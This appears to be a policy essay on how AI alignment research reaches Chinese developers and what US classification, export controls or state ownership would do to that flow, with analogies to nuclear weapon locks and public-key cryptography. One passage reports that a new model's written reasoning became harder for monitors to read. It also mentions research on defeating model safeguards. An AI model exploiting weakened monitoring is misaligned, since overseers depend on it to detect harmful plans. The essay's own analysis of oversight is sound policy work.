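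CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also administers American export controls, so it is hardly a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor. But anyone can download R1-0528 and repeat the test, which makes a false result risky to publish. A more serious problem is that a downloaded model lacks the filters that companies run on their own servers, so part of the gap may come from how companies distribute their models. The large gap is still believable as a measure of how easily people could misuse R1-0528, because they would benefit from the missing filters too, but it is weaker evidence about DeepSeek's own service or its later models.

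Z.ai has changed most since the index stopped collecting evidence. When it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it cited the risk of misuse and first gave the model only to vetted security partners for testing. It then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Safety frameworks are supposed to produce this kind of precaution, and mistakes are hardest to reverse once weights are public. Z.ai then co-wrote the framework for open-weight models. The index's statement that Z.ai had no published framework is therefore partly out of date, although the new document gives general advice to developers and doesn't state Z.ai's own commitments.

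### Why practice lags behind the documents

Domestic regulation is probably the main reason. Chinese authorities have long cared most about content security, which means preventing politically or ideologically unwelcome answers, so a company that wants to stay in business will spend its safety budget on that first. This fits well with the grades Z.ai and Alibaba received, which were tolerable on everyday harms but failing on tests for catastrophic ones.

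The Chinese state also does some of the safety work that American companies do for themselves. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a system of developer obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. A Chinese executive may see little reason to publish thresholds that a regulator could soon replace. The Future of Life Institute criticises this deference as "complete passivity" towards existential risk. That seems too harsh if the rules are good, since a binding rule protects people better than a voluntary promise, but many of the rules on catastrophic risk don't exist yet. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, after a policy issued in May 2026 required developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour.

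A shortage of independent funding is a further constraint. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, according to ChinaTalk. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total and 7% of the American total. An independent evaluator in China might therefore have to seek money from the industry it wants to test. Many Chinese organisations used to get 80–90% of their funding from abroad, but after a 2016 law introduced the registration rules for foreign non-profits, they got that share at home.

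Safety staff are also scarce in China. ChinaTalk compares worrying about AI risk there to a hobby, and even Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has a dedicated safety programme, develops a family of models as well. A developer needs experienced people to design an evaluation for biological-weapons risk, and enough of them to repeat it for every release.

Competition discourages developers everywhere from delaying releases. In China, developers compete for users abroad by releasing open weights, which has become part of the country's geopolitical position. About 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, now build on Chinese ones, according to the Trivium China Podcast. A developer that holds back its weights for a month of testing may lose users to another Chinese company. The popularity of Chinese models also increases the risk to everyone else, because when a base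 model lacks a safeguard, thousands of models built on it can lack it too.

### When a leading developer weakens its framework

If foreign developers can copy a safety framework, they can also copy later changes that weaken it. Anthropic, which introduced the first such policy in 2023, had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

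The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. This doesn't establish that they imitated Anthropic, since competition could have led all four companies to make these changes. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, so it is a poor example of a foreign company following Anthropic.

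No Chinese developer appears to have followed Anthropic's change, mainly because none of those in the index had published a pledge that it could withdraw. The framework that Z.ai co-wrote came out nine months after that change, and it recommends suspending a release whenever a model crosses a red line, whatever competitors are doing. But it also recommends assessing how much danger a model adds to what people can already obtain, and it treats the added risk as minimal if similar capabilities are cheap and accessible. One company's careless release could therefore make the next company's model look acceptable. Tse and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, warning that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases.

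By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause, provided that companies in several countries, including China, stopped together under terms everyone could verify. Chinese state media later dismissed American calls for a slower pace as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The change in conditions matters for publication as an informal channel because a Chinese company could have copied Anthropic's old pledge without waiting for anyone, while a conditional pledge requires nothing of it until the others agree.

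### Laws that require publication

Some governments now require some developers to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk that explains how they set and test thresholds, what safeguards they apply and how they use outside evaluators. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment.

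The law doesn't set the thresholds or require companies to promise to pause. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. Foreign readers will therefore learn about weakened frameworks as reliably as strengthened ones.

Companies may remove details from what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or American national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the complete version for five years. A Chinese developer can read the general rule, such as a promise to restrict a model that passes a certain cyberattack test, but it may not get the test questions or the techniques for drawing out the model's full ability, which are the parts it would need most help with.

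European rules could have a more direct effect abroad because they apply to foreign companies that offer their models in the European Union. Tse and colleagues write that the EU's code of practice requires evaluations, adversarial testing and incident reports for the riskiest openly licensed models. The Future of Life Institute observed that five American and British developers, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A Chinese company that wants European customers may face the same pressure, whether or not it finds the published frameworks persuasive.

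## What classification would reach under state control

If the US government took over an AI company, it could keep the company's alignment research secret. But foreign developers would lose access only to what the company would otherwise have published, and American companies already voluntarily withhold a good deal of their research.

### What companies already withhold

At the start of April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made research harder to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The newspaper's text, which Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces in part, adds a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to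 convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One could not imagine the company releasing its transformer papers now. (The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models.)

An embargo on a paper about cheaper training mainly protects Google's business. But according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had also held back work that showed its own models performing worse or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Research on weaknesses is much closer to alignment than research on training efficiency is. These accounts come from unnamed staff. Google DeepMind also released the Gemma Scope 2 interpretability tools later the same year, so the tighter review didn't stop everything useful to foreign developers.

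*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures disclosure more broadly, scoring 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the middle group.

Part of the fall comes from a harder test, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators and made several others stricter. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they used to disclose, and only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

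The index also counts facts about training data, computing power and customers, so it is only an indirect guide to alignment research. Its most relevant finding is that companies usually say they have tested for risks but often give too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. A Chinese developer therefore already learns the results of many American evaluations, but not how to run them.

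An invented example shows why this baseline matters. A company produces 100 alignment results a year, publishes 40 and keeps 60 private. The government takes it over and classifies 70 of the 100, but the company would have kept 45 of those private anyway, so the public loses 25 results. If the government also releases five results that the company had kept private for commercial reasons, the net loss is 20. Counting all 70 classified results as losses would make the damage look more than three times as large as it was.

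### When the government may classify research

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the general rules for classification (the text is on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page). The order remained in force as of August 2026, according to *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post by the head of ISOO, the government office that oversees classification. The post announced changes to appeals, but not to what officials may classify. More could change later, since an advisory body spent 2025 studying structural reform, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *PIDB Submits 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2026).

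Under the order, the government can classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

- An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- The information belongs to one of eight listed categories.
- The official decides that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

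Private alignment research usually doesn't meet the condition that the government own or control the information. If Anthropic builds a monitor for deceptive models with its own money, no official can classify it under this order, even if a rival wants it. If the government fully took over the company, it would own the monitor, and whether it could classify it would depend on the other conditions.

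The other conditions for classification are easier to meet. The listed categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security, and weapons of mass destruction. A paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards would plausibly qualify if the armed forces used that model.

The order does bar officials from classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security. They also may not classify information to restrain competition or to spare an organisation embarrassment, though companies are free to withhold their own research for either reason. If there is significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified, officials must leave it unclassified.

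These protections are weaker than they look because they depend heavily on the official's judgement. A mathematician might see a proof about how models generalise as basic research with no clear military use. An official who accepted RAND's argument that feedback training is "directly dual use" could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion about a paper on feedback training. The rule on doubtful cases creates no right that a court can enforce. People with authorised access can challenge a decision through internal procedures, but a researcher in Shanghai who needs the paper can't.

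Classification can also spread from one document to others. Anyone who summarises classified information must carry its markings over to the new document, even if they have no authority to classify information themselves. If a laboratory compares 20 monitors on public models and adds one classified result from an unreleased model, the combined paper is partly classified. Individually harmless facts can also become classified together if the combination reveals something new. Under the order, secret material goes in a separate addendum whenever practicable, so that the rest can circulate. That would work well for the monitor comparison, but badly for a paper that is mainly about the secret result.

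If officials can't choose an earlier date, they normally mark classified information for declassification after ten years, or after up to 25 if they consider it sensitive enough. Even ten years is close to permanent for alignment research, since a paper released in 2026 after ten years of secrecy would predate the transformer.

### Other laws on research and publication

National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, gives research some further protection. It covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires limits on such work, the government is supposed to impose them through classification. Otherwise the results should stay unrestricted, unless a statute restricts them.

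The directive does not cover research that a company pays for itself. After a government takeover, the company's alignment team would be doing federally funded work and might be able to invoke the directive. The team would have a good case for a theory paper but a poor one for a monitor built for a single commercial product, because the directive distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and industrial development. The directive is also a presidential policy, so a later president can replace it without congressional approval.

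The US Export Administration Regulations control civilian technology that also has military uses, but they generally don't cover unclassified technology once someone has published it, and posting it on an open website counts as publishing. They also exempt technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. An American company can therefore post an interpretability paper publicly, although it might need a licence to explain the same method privately to engineers in Beijing if it hadn't published the method.

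Both exemptions have limits that matter under state control. The exemption for published work applies only to unclassified material. Researchers lose the exemption for fundamental research if they accept commercial or national security restrictions on publishing. Both exemptions are regulations, so the Commerce Department could also narrow them, though a rule against publishing would invite a First Amendment challenge.

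Two statutes can impose secrecy on private work. One, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, lets defence agencies inspect patent applications. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret for up to a year, and it can renew the order. The Act applies only to inventions in patent applications, so a company that publishes an alignment method without seeking a patent avoids it.

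The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is much stricter but covers a narrow subject. It restricts data about nuclear weapons design, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. The restriction applies from the moment someone creates the data, no matter who owns it, unless the government has declassified it. A paper on sparse autoencoders would fall well outside the act, but a company that wrote detailed questions to test whether its model could design a nuclear bomb might create restricted data by accident.

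### Licences, contracts and ownership

The effect of state control on publication depends on which of these rules it brings into play.

A licensing system would leave the research in private hands, and the power to refuse a licence probably wouldn't give the government "control" of the company's information. In a predecessor to the current order, the White House defined control as the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it. On that definition, a licensing office wouldn't control a safety method that a company's own staff had invented. Under the current order, however, a licensee that produces information it believes needs classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

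Congress could go further and make secrecy a condition of the licence. American courts are very reluctant to let the government forbid private publication in advance, so they might strike down a broad condition. They would be more likely to uphold a narrow one covering test questions about pathogens.

Contracts extend the government's power to classify because research that a company does for an agency counts as produced for the government. If the Department of War pays for a method of controlling AI agents, it can classify the method. A standard defence contract clause also forbids contractors to release even unclassified information about the work without approval, unless the contracting officer has agreed that the work is fundamental research. The company's other research is in principle free of these restrictions, but the same people may work on both and might submit everything for review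 to avoid a mistake.

Even the half-ownership that Senator Sanders proposed wouldn't by itself make a company's research government property, because a shareholder owns shares in the company, not its research papers. Government directors could still vote against publishing, as any directors can. Research withheld this way would be secret but not classified, so the order's time limits and its ban on hiding embarrassing results wouldn't apply.

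Under full ownership, the government could classify any alignment result that met the remaining conditions. It could also control who does the research. Security clearances normally go only to American citizens, and many people at American AI companies come from other countries. A takeover could therefore reduce both the amount of alignment research and the share that becomes public.

The government may not need any of these formal arrangements. *Locked Down*, an August 2026 commentary by Leicht, describes a stage of state control with no new laws, in which officials tell developers that they want a say in security decisions and the developers agree. Leicht thinks they agree partly because they fear what officials might do otherwise and partly because they share the officials' concerns. His essay is mostly about access to models, but a company in that position would probably also ask officials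 before publishing a new way to defeat safeguards.

### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two of the world's most capable models without owning any part of Anthropic, the company that made them. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, was available to far fewer people. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model.

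The operative sentence of Lutnick's letter applied to the "export, re-export, or transfer" of the two models to any destination or any foreign person, as reprinted from Bloomberg in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It included "deemed exports", the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

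The order affected far more people than its wording covered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying, because it had no quick way to block only foreigners. The ban also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

But the order did not restrict Anthropic's other models, and its operative sentence doesn't mention research papers, interpretability tools or the company's safety framework. A developer in Hangzhou could still download everything Anthropic had published. The government also relied partly on a military intelligence rule that applies only to items covered by the export regulations, which generally exclude published technology.

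The order could still have interfered with new alignment research, because restricting a model can prevent safety papers from being written even if the papers themselves are unrestricted. Foreign researchers at Anthropic needed a licence to study either model until 26 June, when a second letter exempted the company's foreign staff for Mythos 5. The letter also exempted a list of approved organisations but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, would also have needed a licence to continue.

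The order's legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had previously aimed controls at a model's weights, not at the model as such. Commerce had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority.

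If the department's view prevailed, unpublished know-how needed to build or use a controlled model might also count as controlled technology. An American engineer might then need a licence to help a foreign laboratory fit a safeguard, but not to post the instructions publicly. Export controls would thus encourage publication and do the most damage to direct help, which conveys the tacit knowledge that papers leave out.

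The procedure gave little protection against mistakes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce regularly sends companies unpublished "is-informed" letters about exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for new technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

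Commerce withdrew the controls on both models after about two and a half weeks. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk of diversion. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

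Other developers will have noticed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of government-approved partners. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### Government tests that are already secret

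Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

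The order also states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing for developing, publishing or releasing models. Commerce could still require a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it relied on a different law.

A test that the government develops counts as produced by or for the government, so officials can classify it without the state controlling any company. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but these are unlikely to include a Chinese company. Well-designed tests of whether a model can carry out serious cyberattacks are among the most useful kinds of safety knowledge, and they have therefore already become partly secret.

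The voluntary framework for developers is a more worrying case because the White House withheld it without classifying it. The order treats the tests and the threshold as classified, but not the framework, and observers had expected to read it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the administration had no plans to publish it. Even many American developers didn't know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

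Classification law therefore sets only a minimum level of secrecy. A government can leave a document unclassified and still keep it in a drawer.

### What would probably survive

No agency has published a classification guide for alignment research, so the table gives the author's judgement. The author assumes that the government fully owns the leading American laboratories, and that officials follow the current order but lean towards caution.

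| Material | Likely fate (author's judgement) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| General theory | Mostly stays public | It is closest to basic research, and an official would struggle to describe specific damage |
| Methods tested on open models | Mostly stays public, after a delay | Others can repeat the work, but officials may hold back methods that also improve performance |
| Tools | Divided | General testing software reveals little, while components fitted to a private model reveal how it works |
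| Safety frameworks | A shortened version stays public | Principles are harmless to publish, but exact thresholds show what the government fears and what it can detect |
| Results on unreleased models | Mostly secret | They describe the capabilities and weaknesses of systems that the state may use |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Secret first and for longest | They can contain weapons knowledge, and the government already classifies some cyber tests |

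The entry for frameworks is among the least certain. Publishing a framework can reassure the public, and some state laws now require it. But those laws might not bind a federal laboratory, and the framework withheld in August 2026 shows that officials can easily decide reassuring the public isn't worth the trouble.

Testing methods on open models depends on someone continuing to release good ones. A nationalised American laboratory might stop releasing them, which would make Chinese models more important as shared test subjects. China could restrict its models too. A July 2026 column in Business Standard cites reports that China's Ministry of Commerce met major technology companies to discuss possible export bans on their best models. If both countries kept their strongest models at home, researchers could still publish methods but would have to test them on increasingly outdated systems.

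The table can be checked roughly against the American research that Chinese developers have used. The 2017 work on learning from human preferences would probably have remained public because it used video games and simulated robots. Gemma Scope would have had a good chance of remaining public because it was built for open models. Constitutional AI is more doubtful because Anthropic developed it on its own private models and it also made them more useful. The study of harmful concepts that inspired the Qwen team's safety experiment also examined one of Anthropic's private models. A cautious official might have kept the last two secret, and they are among the clearest examples of American safety work that Chinese developers adopted.

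Classification would probably remove more than the dangerous material. Theory and general principles would be most likely to stay public, but a developer needs results on capable models to know which ideas work. Universities could fill part of the gap by testing methods on open models, but they would have more trouble replacing studies that only the owner of a frontier model can carry out.

### How published work loses value

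After a takeover, the government couldn't recall papers that are already public. The order lets officials reclassify some declassified documents, but only if they can reasonably recover the information without attracting undue attention. They could not recover every copy of Anthropic's constitutional AI paper in China, and most company papers were never classified.

Published work becomes less useful as models change. Sparse autoencoders need retraining for each new model. General methods last longer, but they can also stop working.

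An important example is monitoring a model's written reasoning, which a second program can search for signs that the model is planning something harmful. The method works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing and the monitor can understand it. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, was harder to monitor.

An older paper that recommends this kind of monitoring is still free to download, but a developer who relied on it for a model like Astra might get a false sense of security. A warning that the method had weakened would help her more than another description of it. Under state control, the government might classify that warning because it reveals a weakness in a leading model, and would be especially likely to do so if the model was unreleased. Foreign developers could then follow the old instructions without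 learning that they no longer work.

The effect of classification would depend heavily on how quickly published methods become obsolete. Suppose, for illustration, that foreign developers can use 90 published methods, that a third of them become obsolete each year, and that 30 new ones appear. The total stays at 90. If new publication stopped, the total would fall to 60 after one year, 40 after two and about 27 after three. If half of the new methods still appeared, it would be about 58 after three years and would settle near 45. Old papers would soften the loss at first, but by the third year most of the remaining value would depend on what the government still let researchers publish.

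Classifying American alignment research might take time to affect foreign developers. If a Chinese company's best model resembles an American model from the previous year, American research from that year may suit it well. That research would be less useful if Chinese models caught up or used a different design. It would also help less with sudden dangers, because a developer needs a warning before its own model reaches the point where they appear.

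### Governments that publish

State ownership gives a government the power to classify research, but the government can choose to publish instead. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of a government department, and it publishes research and test results and has released its Inspect testing platform as free software. In its first public results, in May 2024, the institute replaced the names of the five models it tested with colours. Readers could learn how the tests worked and how current models performed, but could not link a result to a particular company's product.

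American agencies can do this too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its tests of DeepSeek's models, which gave Chinese engineers information about weaknesses in their safeguards.

A government laboratory would be more open than a company in a few respects. American copyright doesn't protect work that federal employees write as part of their jobs, so anyone in the United States could copy and adapt it. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request records from federal agencies but not from private companies. It exempts classified records and trade secrets, and Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document even after someone has requested it, as long as it hasn't already been released with proper authority. But a request might eventually make public an unclassified study that a company would have withheld for commercial reasons.

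The British example is limited because the institute tests frontier models but doesn't build them, so publishing its methods reveals little about how to make a stronger one. A nationalised American laboratory would do its safety research in the same building as its most valuable capability research, often with the same people. Its managers would therefore have stronger reasons for secrecy than the British institute has.

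How much research was classified would depend largely on which agency was in charge. A civilian science agency usually gains standing from the research it publishes, while an intelligence agency has to protect its methods and what it knows about its adversaries. Leicht recommends dividing authority over frontier AI between intelligence and civilian agencies, mainly to prevent a dangerous concentration of power. The same division could help keep alignment research public if the civilian agency had its own right to publish. The June 2026 order instead favored the intelligence agencies by giving the NSA's director the final decision on which models count as covered.

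## Protective knowledge under state secrecy: nuclear locks, ciphers and reactors

Governments have controlled other fields where some of the knowledge protects people. In the early 1960s American officials told the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons while keeping the weapons' designs secret. British and American agencies hid important discoveries about ciphers for years. Soviet reactor designers knew of a dangerous flaw but never made sure operators understood it. These cases give some idea of what might happen to alignment research in a state-controlled laboratory.

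### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. By 1960 the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons in allied European countries. According to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, American officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone psychotic might try to fire one. President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until his government had plans to install locks. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), he committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

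The early locks were fairly simple. A four-digit code, for example, has 10,000 combinations. Someone trying one every ten seconds would need up to 28 hours to find the right one, which gives guards time to respond. But a thief with tools and some knowledge of the weapon might bypass the lock.

Later devices were harder to defeat because engineers built them into the weapon's electrical system and limited the number of attempts. If a device has a six-digit code and allows five attempts, a guesser's chance of success is one in 200,000. Engineers also have to choose which circuits the lock interrupts, and make sure a fire can't bypass it and the right code always works. They can't fully explain these choices without revealing a good deal about the weapon.

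The United States deliberately publicised the basic idea behind its nuclear locks. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) describes how the idea reached the Soviet Union through a 1961 magazine article, a December 1962 speech by the Pentagon lawyer John McNaughton, direct contact, and a 1963 Pugwash conference, one of a series at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. The article appeared before Kennedy's order and the speech only six months after it, so the United States was telling the Soviet Union about the locks while still fitting them to its own weapons.

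Soviet engineers could learn from this that a coded lock was practical and why the Americans wanted one. They didn't learn how an American warhead worked, and they had to design their own locks. A government that owned an AI laboratory could likewise describe a safeguard without revealing the model it protects.

### Why complex devices require trust

An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion would threaten other countries too, so a state with good safety technology has a reason to share it even with an enemy. Ding asks why the United States has only sometimes done so. Other explanations focus on politics, such as how friendly the two countries are, but Ding thinks the technology's complexity also matters.

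A state can share a basic device by describing it in general terms, which reveals little about its weapons. A description of a complex device leaves out too much tacit knowledge, so experts from the two countries have to work together. The closer they work, the more likely they are to reveal sensitive information about their weapons, so governments will allow this only if the scientists involved already trust each other. Ding tests the theory on four cases.

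| Recipient | Period | Technology | Outcome | Explanation in Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic locks | Shared | A general description was enough |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex locks | Withheld | Too little trust between the two countries' experts |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex locks | Withheld | Too little trust between the two countries' experts |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex safety and security technology | Shared | Experts had built up trust by working together |

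A hypothetical example shows why written instructions might fail. An American laboratory sends Pakistan a 200-page manual for a modern lock. Pakistani engineers build one, and it passes every bench test, but after a year of transport by truck it sometimes rejects the correct code. The American engineers once had a similar problem and suspect a particular connector, but they can't be sure without seeing how the lock fits into the weapon, which would require Pakistan to show them the inside of its bomb.

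The recipient of a nuclear lock also needs to trust the donor. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling Pakistan's weapons. A manual could not have reassured them, because it might not have mentioned the switch.

American and Russian scientists had more time to get to know each other. In 1988 they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods of checking compliance with a treaty. The directors of their weapons laboratories exchanged visits in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. From 1994, scientists from the two countries worked together on protecting warheads and on storing and monitoring the material used to make them. They agreed on security rules in advance and mostly discussed procedures and general techniques rather than specific designs.

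China's weapons laboratories began a similar exchange with their American counterparts in the mid-1990s, but it ended after a congressional report in 1999 accused China of stealing American weapon designs. The scientists had only about five years to build trust, and continuing would have been very damaging politically.

### How well the nuclear cases support the theory

Ding explains convincingly why complex devices are hard to share. Whether complexity explains the four outcomes is less clear, because only one case involves a basic device. Anything else unusual about US-Soviet relations between 1961 and 1963 could also explain why the United States shared the locks then.

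The Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and made both governments more interested in preventing accidents. The law also changed when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The treaty forbids the United States from helping countries without recognised nuclear status to make nuclear weapons. It doesn't recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state, so American lawyers had a reason to object to sharing nuclear locks with Pakistan that they did not have in 1962.

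Politics could also explain, without any reference to locks, why the United States helped Russia more than China in the 1990s. Russia had just lost its empire, its government was short of money, and American officials feared that thieves would steal poorly guarded nuclear material. China was a rising power, and its relations with the United States had been difficult since its army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989.

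But political friendliness doesn't explain the Soviet case well. At the height of the Cold War, the United States shared the principle of nuclear locks with the Soviet Union, its most dangerous enemy, yet it was later reluctant to give China more detailed information about them. Ding's theory explains this well, since a magazine article about the principle of a lock can't expose much.

Trust between scientists is hard to measure. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that scientific cooperation between the United States and China began after the political opening of the early 1970s and soon extended to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety. American and Chinese scientists had therefore been in contact for about two decades when the question of complex locks arose. A supporter of Ding's theory can reasonably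 reply that civilian contacts don't create the trust needed to discuss warheads, but the theory would be easier to test if Ding specified in advance how much contact, and what kind, is enough.

Relationships between scientists can outlast a political quarrel. From 2014 to 2020, Stanford University ran a programme with Chinese nuclear experts on dangers such as nuclear and radiological terrorism. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) explains that the programme built on long-standing ties between the two countries' scientists. Terrorism was also a relatively easy subject, because neither side had to reveal how its own warheads worked.

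It is also uncertain how much the Soviet Union gained from the American disclosures. According to Podvig (2025), a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, early Soviet weapons had no comparable locks, and these came "much later". Instead, units checked the codes in a launch order against codes the General Staff had distributed in advance. Warheads for the first intercontinental missiles were probably kept in storage, which made an unauthorised launch less likely. Soviet commanders therefore had less need of locks until they started keeping armed missiles ready to fire.

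By 1991, according to two experts, Pavlov and Blair, all Soviet long-range weapons on land and at sea had electronic locks that needed codes from the leadership (Los Angeles Times, 1991). American submarine missiles did not have such locks at the time, so in this respect the Soviet Union had gone further than the United States, which had publicised the idea. However, Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want control over their officers and might have developed the locks without American help. Washington is well established to have shared the idea, but the effect on Soviet weapons is partly an inference.

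### Secret discoveries in cryptography

Cryptography relies less on tacit knowledge. An encryption method is a mathematical procedure that a competent reader can usually implement from a full description. When a government keeps such a method secret, the secrecy is often all that stops others from using it.

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key, for example by sending a courier. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that this might be unnecessary, and in 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. GCHQ kept both discoveries secret until 1997. Meanwhile, in the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea, now called public-key cryptography, in 1976. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced essentially the same method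 as Cocks's.

Diffie and Hellman's method requires little of a reader, as a small example shows. Anna and Ben publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. Then each secretly chooses a number, 4 for Anna and 3 for Ben.

- Anna calculates 5⁴ = 625, divides by 23 and sends Ben the remainder, 4.
- Ben calculates 5³ = 125, divides by 23 and sends Anna the remainder, 10.
- Anna raises Ben's number to her secret power, 10⁴ = 10,000, and gets a remainder of 18.
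- Ben raises Anna's number to his secret power, 4³ = 64, and also gets a remainder of 18.

They now share the key 18, though neither of them sent it. An eavesdropper sees only 5, 23, 4 and 10. With numbers this small, she could find the secrets by trying every possibility. With numbers hundreds of digits long, no known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a useful time. Anyone who could program a computer could use the method after reading the paper, without meeting its inventors.

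Public-key cryptography now protects ordinary purchases and messages on the internet. Secrecy at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, delayed this by a few years at most, because outside researchers found the same ideas. GCHQ also seems to have got little practical use from its head start. Most of the benefit came from applications that academics and companies developed after those researchers published.

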